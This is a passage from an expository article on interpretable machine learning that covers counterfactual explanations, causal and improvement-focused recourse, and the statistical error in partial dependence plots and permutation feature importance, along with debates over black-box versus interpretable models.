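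MOC had the highest hypervolume overall, followed closely by NICE. MOC's counterfactuals changed fewer features than NICE's and were often closer to the applicant, but NICE's were closer to real data. WhatIf was the fastest but changed the most features. NICE was faster than MOC on small datasets but took about twice as long as MOC on data with 100 features, where NICE may have to check 5,050 candidates for each criterion.

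Both benchmarks scored the methods on the four objectives that MOC was designed to optimise, so they show that MOC is good at solving the problem as its developers defined it, but not that it produces better explanations. Neither study surveyed people on whether the counterfactuals helped them, and the 2020 paper leaves open how a user should choose from the set.

The fourth objective was also a rather weak measure of realism. A candidate can be close to one isolated customer and still lie in a region with hardly any data. In *CountARFactuals*, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) replaced it with an estimate of how common cases like the candidate are. They trained an adversarial random forest to distinguish real data from artificial data, then repeatedly improved the artificial data and retrained the forest until it could no longer distinguish the two. On simulated data, where the true probability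 of each case is known, the new measure had a median correlation of 0.84 with that probability, compared with 0.69 for the old one.

Dandl and colleagues also used the forest to generate counterfactuals directly. For a poorly rated coffee from Taiwan, one counterfactual changed the country to Colombia, the variety to one common there, and the altitude from 800 to about 1,736 metres. The combination is realistic but doesn't help a grower in Taiwan. They warn that plausible counterfactuals are not recommendations for action.

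### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

A counterfactual describes one changed case, but applicants are likely to read more into it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old applicant whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years. She assumes that saving even more would do no harm and that the advice will still hold when she is 34, either of which may be false. A random forest can approve a balance of $14,000 and refuse a higher one, and she can't tell from the explanation whether that would happen to her.

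They propose that the bank check this and state the result on an "explanation card". Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, and the advice to the applicant is to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount also works as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. The card also lists a change of job as something that may alter the decision.

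Acting on a counterfactual also changes things that the counterfactual holds fixed. Someone who wants a higher income usually has to change position or gain experience, and gets older in the meantime. In the German credit data, a new job would also reset the length of employment, which is one of the model's features. Recourse, meaning advice on real actions that would bring a better decision, therefore requires knowing how the features affect one another. Causal recourse uses this knowledge to find the least demanding action that will probably lead the model to accept the person.

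Even then, the action may change the model's prediction without improving the outcome the model is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts a low risk of Covid. The model uses symptoms, so a visitor could get in by taking cough drops but would be just as infectious. If the hospital promises to admit visitors who follow such advice, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, a visitor may follow the advice and still be turned away once the model changes.

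### Advice that improves the outcome

ICR replaces the goal of acceptance with the goal of improvement. It looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the person does a | what is known about the person) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome itself, such as not being infected, and γ is a probability that the user chooses. Causal recourse has the model's prediction in place of Y. Since treating symptoms doesn't change who is infected, ICR recommends only actions on causes, such as vaccination.

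The hospital also wants the model to recognise the improvement. If the model's scores are accurate for people who follow the advice, their average score is at least γ. Accepted people have a score of at most 1, and rejected people have at most the decision threshold t. If η is the share accepted, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and so

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of them.

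König and colleagues tested ICR on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. In the three where people could easily game the model, counterfactuals and causal recourse almost never led to real improvement. One of these models predicted programming skill partly from a person's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The recommendations from the two standard methods were only to polish the GitHub profile, while ICR's were to get a degree or gain experience. ICR's recommendations also usually held up when the researchers refitted the model on the same data, unlike those of the other methods.

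ICR's advice takes more effort to follow, and some applicants would no doubt prefer the easier route. More seriously, the method requires a causal graph with no hidden common causes, and its more individualised version requires the full equations of the data-generating process. The experiments assumed that this knowledge was correct, but in practice an organisation will rarely have it.

An ordinary counterfactual can be more useful than ICR to a person who wants to contest a decision. A visitor who learns that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they came from another country has a reason to object, even though they can't change where they come from. Such an explanation has to be faithful to the model, including its mistakes.

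### When many people follow the advice

If many people follow the same advice, the data change, and a model refitted on the new data may no longer give them a better prediction for what they did. For example, once enough applicants use tools that produce daily GitHub activity automatically, that activity stops being a sign of skill. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) studied when advice still works after the model is refitted. They proved that, without hidden common causes, it can fail only if the advice changes an effect of the outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill, or if the advice people get depends on such an effect.

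In their experiments, the researchers let rejected applicants follow the advice, then refitted the model on a mixture of old and new data. In a setting based on real college grades, these applicants' acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% under both counterfactuals and causal recourse. Under ICR, it did not change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the drop shows how badly standard advice can fail but is not an estimate of how often it does. They advise organisations not to rely on standard counterfactuals for recourse.

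Advice to change a cause of the outcome can fail too. In one of their constructed examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be less able to work independently. If these people get degrees, only 18% of them are qualified. Once they make up 20% of the data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to about 43%, so the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. König and colleagues show that this can't happen under certain assumptions, for example if the unobserved influences on the outcome are redrawn before people reapply.

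ICR changes the advice and mostly leaves the model unchanged. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside the Munich group, describes how to design the two together. The bank predicts how applicants will respond to a model, retrains it on the expected result, and repeats this until the model stops changing. The researchers prove that it does stop changing if people's responses are weak enough. In their tests on credit data, accounting for causal effects produced models that rewarded gaming less. The proofs cover only linear models, and the bank still has to know how the features affect one another and the outcome.

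## Judging what an explanation shows about the world

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) examines when a PDP or an importance score supports a conclusion about the world. In its example, a researcher has data on 918 patients and wants to know how heart disease relates to age, chest pain and other features. She trains a random forest on 60% of the patients and plots its average prediction for realistic patients of each age. The predicted risk rises with age and has a small bump somewhere between 50 and 55. The bump could reflect a real pattern in heart disease, or it could disappear if she trained the forest on other patients.

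### Three targets

Burk and colleagues distinguish three things that an importance score can be about. The same distinction works for effect curves.

| Target | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted model | This forest predicts a higher risk for older patients. | One model, and enough cases to compute the curve precisely |
| The learning procedure | Forests trained on data like these usually predict a higher risk for older patients. | Several refits on different samples, with intervals that allow for the overlap between samples |
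| The data-generating process | Older patients have a higher risk. | The same refits, plus a reason to think the procedure gets the relationship right on average |

A bank's auditor usually needs only the first kind of claim, because the bank uses one particular model to decide on loans. The heart researcher wants to make the third kind of claim, and uses the forest only for that purpose.

To make the third kind precise, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues define a true PDP and a true PFI. These are what an analyst would get by applying the two methods to f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases with features x. Nobody knows this function outside simulations, but the definition makes it possible to say how wrong a curve is. If f̂ is the fitted model, the expected squared error of its PDP at a value x is

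E[ (PD_f(x) − PD_f̂(x))² ] = ( PD_f(x) − E[PD_f̂(x)] )² + Var[ PD_f̂(x) ]

The expectation is over all the models the procedure would produce from different training samples. The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over those models. The second is the variation from one model to the next. Computing the curve from a limited number of cases adds a further error.

### Refitting and its limits

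The researcher can measure the variation by refitting. The 2023 paper recommends about 15 refits, each on a random part of the data, with the curve or score computed on the rest. The average of the 15 results is the estimate, and its variance is

V = (1/m + n₂/n₁) × s²

where m is the number of refits, s² is the variance among their results, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test cases. The textbook formula has only the 1/m, which would be right if every refit used new patients. In practice the refits share many patients, so they resemble one another too closely. With 15 refits and 63% of the data for training, the extra term makes the confidence interval about three times as wide.

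In 10,000 simulated repetitions with random forests and 1,000 cases, uncorrected intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so only 38% of the time for the PDP and 41% for PFI. The correction raised these figures to 86% and 89%. For PFI in linear models, it raised the figure only from 25% to 68%. As the number of refits rose from 2 to 30, the intervals got narrower but contained the right value less often, because refitting adds no new data. Beyond about 20 refits, they hardly narrowed further.

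These tests used the procedure's own average result as the "right value", rather than the truth. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the two are the same for the PDP if the procedure is unbiased, meaning its predictions are correct on average over training samples. For PFI, the proof also requires squared error and realistic replacement values, as in CFI. Researchers can hardly test for bias on real data, and some procedures are biased on purpose. The LASSO, for example, shrinks a linear model's coefficients to make its predictions more stable.

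When the heart researcher refits her forest 15 times, the rise in risk with age remains but the bump becomes smoother, so at least part of the bump came from the fitting. Cholesterol, which ranked near the top in the single forest, now ranks below sex and an ECG measurement taken during exercise. Only two features, the type of chest pain and the slope of an ECG segment, have importance intervals that exclude zero.

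*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to the curves that software computes, and to ALE. It splits the error into bias and variance from the model, and bias and variance from computing the curve on limited data. For a centred PDP, the variance from limited data depends on how much the individual curves differ in shape. If they all had the same shape, a single case would be enough to draw the PDP. ALE needs more data because each interval uses only the cases that fall within it.

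They also tested whether analysts should compute curves on training data or held-back data, which practitioners disagree about. Training data could in theory add bias, but in their simulations the added bias was negligible and the larger number of cases mattered more. In one test with an overfitted XGBoost model, the variance of the ALE curve was 4.66 on held-back data and 1.02 on training data. The held-back set had 250 cases for about 100 intervals, so each interval had only two or three. Cross-validation, which averages the curves from five models trained on different parts of the data, reduced the variance to 0.66. These results apply to effect curves, but PFI still needs unseen data because a model's errors on its own training cases are too small.

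Their results also show how much error an interval can miss. In a simulation where two features had a correlation of 0.9, the PDP of a well-tuned XGBoost model had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.29 was squared bias. With eight times as much data, the error was still 0.18, almost all of it bias. An analyst who refitted this model would have seen nearly identical curves each time and could easily have trusted them. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one smooth curve per feature and, in this case, one surface per pair of features, had an error of only 0.009. The GAM had an advantage because the true formula had exactly the form it assumes, but the comparison shows that trying another type of model can reveal bias that refitting the same type does not.

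### Four ways to be wrong

The pitfalls paper by Molnar and colleagues gives an example of each of the main mistakes people make when they use a model to draw conclusions about the world. The first is interpreting a model that fits badly. They generated data from Y = X1² + X2 − 5X1X2 + noise and trained three models. The linear model had a high error on both training and test data, and its partial dependence plots (PDPs) were straight lines where the true ones curve. The random forest had a low training error but a much higher test error, and its PDPs were jagged, especially at the ends. A support vector machine had low errors on both and came closest to the true curves. An analyst with real data can't see the true curves but can compare the models' errors. A high test error doesn't always mean a bad model, because the features may contain little information about the outcome.

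In the second example, the target is the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature, X1, has no effect. A random forest trained on 100 cases can still produce a PDP that seems to show an effect of X1. When the researchers drew new data and retrained the forest ten times, the curves varied so much that the first one was little evidence of an effect.

The third mistake is to test many features without correcting for the number of tests. If an analyst runs independent tests on 50 useless features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%, and the average number of false alarms is 2.5. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.1% per feature, but the analyst will then miss more features that do matter. Burk and colleagues consider this strictness appropriate for confirming a hypothesis. For exploration,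 they say it is often enough to limit the expected share of false alarms among the features declared important.

A model can pass all these checks and still mislead about causes. In the fourth example, Molnar and colleagues simulated five features and fitted

ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

The model explains 94% of the variance in the outcome (R² = 0.943), and all five coefficients are about equally large. But x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause the outcome. A predictive model will use any feature that improves its predictions, including consequences of the outcome, just as a symptom helps to predict a disease. The PDP of x₃ is a straight line with a slope of −0.327, but raising x₃ in the real world would not change the outcome.

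A PDP shows an average causal effect if the model predicts well and the other features are a valid adjustment set. Suppose the bank wants to know whether larger loans cause more defaults. The other features must account for anything that influences both loan size and repayment, such as income. They should not include anything that the loan amount changes, such as the monthly instalment, because the PDP would hold it fixed and hide part of the effect. Under these conditions, the PDP is the same calculation as the adjustment formula from causal inference, which averages the expected outcome over the other features. The analyst needs knowledge of lending and borrowers to judge whether the conditions hold, and can't get it by examining the model.

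### Why not use a readable model?

Some critics think analysts shouldn't explain black boxes in the first place, at least where the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining them is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants courts and hospitals to use models that are interpretable by design. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also objects that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

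The Munich group agrees with much of this. In the pitfalls paper, Molnar and colleagues list using complex models unnecessarily as a mistake in its own right. They repeat Molnar's advice to start with readable models, and add that a black box's gain in accuracy should be both statistically significant and relevant in practice. They cite a comparison in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and credit scoring studies in which simple models were competitive.

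The group's own examples don't always follow this advice. In the heart disease example, the researcher chooses the random forest because its prediction error is 0.125, against 0.130 for logistic regression. That is about 4% lower, and many doctors would probably accept the higher error for a model they could interpret.

The disagreement is about what to do when the readable model is clearly worse. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) reply to Rudin that a readable model is no solution if it describes the phenomenon badly. This is a good argument in science, where the model is a tool for learning about something else. It is weaker for decisions about people, because a rejected applicant has an interest in the actual reason for the decision, and a readable model supplies it without a second method that could be misread.

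Researchers have also begun to combine the two approaches. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a paper with an LMU affiliation, uses the splitting criterion from the group's GADGET method to build a model that is readable from the start. The method trains a black box, finds the regions in which each feature's effect is nearly uniform, and fits one curve per region to the data, after which the black box is no longer needed. On 24 datasets, the new models never did worse than a GAM, and on more than half they matched or beat a GAM with added pairwise interactions. Participants in a 25-person study answered questions more accurately from these curves than from the heatmaps that pairwise models require.

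### What is an explanation for?

Zachary Lipton objects that interpretability researchers promise trust, fairness and understanding without defining what a method has to achieve. Maya Krishnan questions the concept of interpretability itself and distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. For example, a refusal may have been made for a bad reason even if a good one existed.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) accept most of this criticism of their own field, explainable AI (XAI). They describe eight misconceptions and consider the most important to be the belief that an explanation method needs no purpose. They also object to methods whose pictures look convincing because they match what people expect, since such pictures can create unwarranted trust in a model. They propose stating a method's purpose first and deriving the test from it. A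 method for debugging should help developers find bugs, and a method for learning about the world should recover known relationships in simulations.

They also criticise researchers who define desirable properties, optimise a method for them, and then score competing methods on the same properties. They name no papers, but this describes the benchmarks of MOC, the group's own counterfactual method, fairly well.

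Statisticians elsewhere have come to a similar view. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several ways a feature can be irrelevant. The model's output might not depend on the feature, the feature might carry no information about the outcome, it might not improve the best achievable prediction, or changing it might have no causal effect. In the five-feature example, x₃ is relevant to the model but causally irrelevant. They advise against comparing methods in a benchmark unless the methods target the same kind of irrelevance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still finds no consistent definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" in the wider field.

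The group's most detailed answer to Lipton is to treat interpretation as statistical inference, which already has standards for a well-posed question. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model, which calls for suspicion, from using it to learn about the world, which requires some trust. They set out five steps for learning from a model and illustrate them with a researcher called Laura, who studies how pupils' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics.

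1. Laura states the question formally: what is E[Y | X_p], the expected maths grade given the Portuguese grade?
2. She checks that a perfect model could answer it. Her neural network uses many other features too, but averaging a perfect model's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade would give exactly E[Y | X_p].
3. She turns this calculation into a method that works for any model. The result is the M-plot, the curve that averages only over real cases near each value.
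4. She estimates the curve from her data, adding copies of the pupils with slightly altered Portuguese grades because teachers' marks are imprecise.
5. She refits the model to get confidence intervals. They are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20) and wide outside that range, where there are few pupils.

In the loan example, the M-plot was misleading because it mixed the effect of the loan with that of age. For Laura, the M-plot is the right choice because she wants to know how two grades are related rather than what would happen if one of them changed. To find out whether tutoring in Portuguese improves maths grades, she would need a causal model or a PDP that meets the conditions for a causal interpretation.

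The example is less convincing as a case for black boxes. Laura's network has a squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for her linear model, but the network uses every feature and the linear model uses only the Portuguese grade. A linear model with all the features would have been a fairer comparison.

### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often find that two explanation methods give different answers about the same model. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered this in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that practitioners then have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any, and proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. This would reduce the confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

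Other researchers have altered models so that SHAP or LIME produces whatever explanation they want. Freiesleben and König reply that this doesn't make the methods wrong, because any simple description of a complex model leaves things out. They argue that different methods leave out different things, and that nobody can manipulate the results of all of them all the time. They concede that the results are therefore very hard to interpret and that analysts may need several kinds of evidence.

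This reply works well when the methods measure different things, as SHAP and PFI did for the 20 noise features, but less well when both are meant to show how much each feature contributed to one prediction. If one explanation attributes an applicant's rejection to her income and another attributes it to her age, she doesn't know which to contest, and a bank that can choose between them may choose the more convenient one.

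Even the Munich authors disagree about unrealistic cases. The pitfalls paper accepts them for some questions about the model, while *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), an outside critique, warns that they can make shuffling highly misleading. Freiesleben and König, who co-wrote the pitfalls paper with others, are closer to the critics in their own paper. They accept unrealistic cases for debugging and robustness checks, but point out that models that fit the same data equally well can make completely different predictions outside it. The stricter position is better for claims about the world, because the answer would otherwise depend on which model the analyst happened to train.

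### Use in applied research

Scientists have used these methods to study crop yields, personality and seasonal rainfall. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, such researchers know they are describing a model but often imply that the effects also exist in the world. The 2023 paper by Molnar and colleagues cites six applied papers that draw confidence bands around PDPs, on subjects including fish stocks and air quality. All six leave out or underestimate the variation between refitted models. The pitfalls paper adds that analysts often fail to state their goal in advance and, as far as its authors know, mostly ignore the multiple-testing problem. These are experts' observations and a few examples, so they show that the mistakes occur in published work but not how often.

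The group tested its refitting methods and corrected intervals on tabular data, mostly simulated and with few features. Freiesleben and colleagues consider images, audio and video an open problem, because scientists ask about objects and words while the model receives pixels and sound frequencies. They are also sceptical about looking for the answer inside a neural network. They call the analysis of single units hopeless, giving the example of a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. That argument doesn't rule out finding meaning in patterns across many units, but anyone who found such a pattern would still have to show that it corresponds to something in the world.
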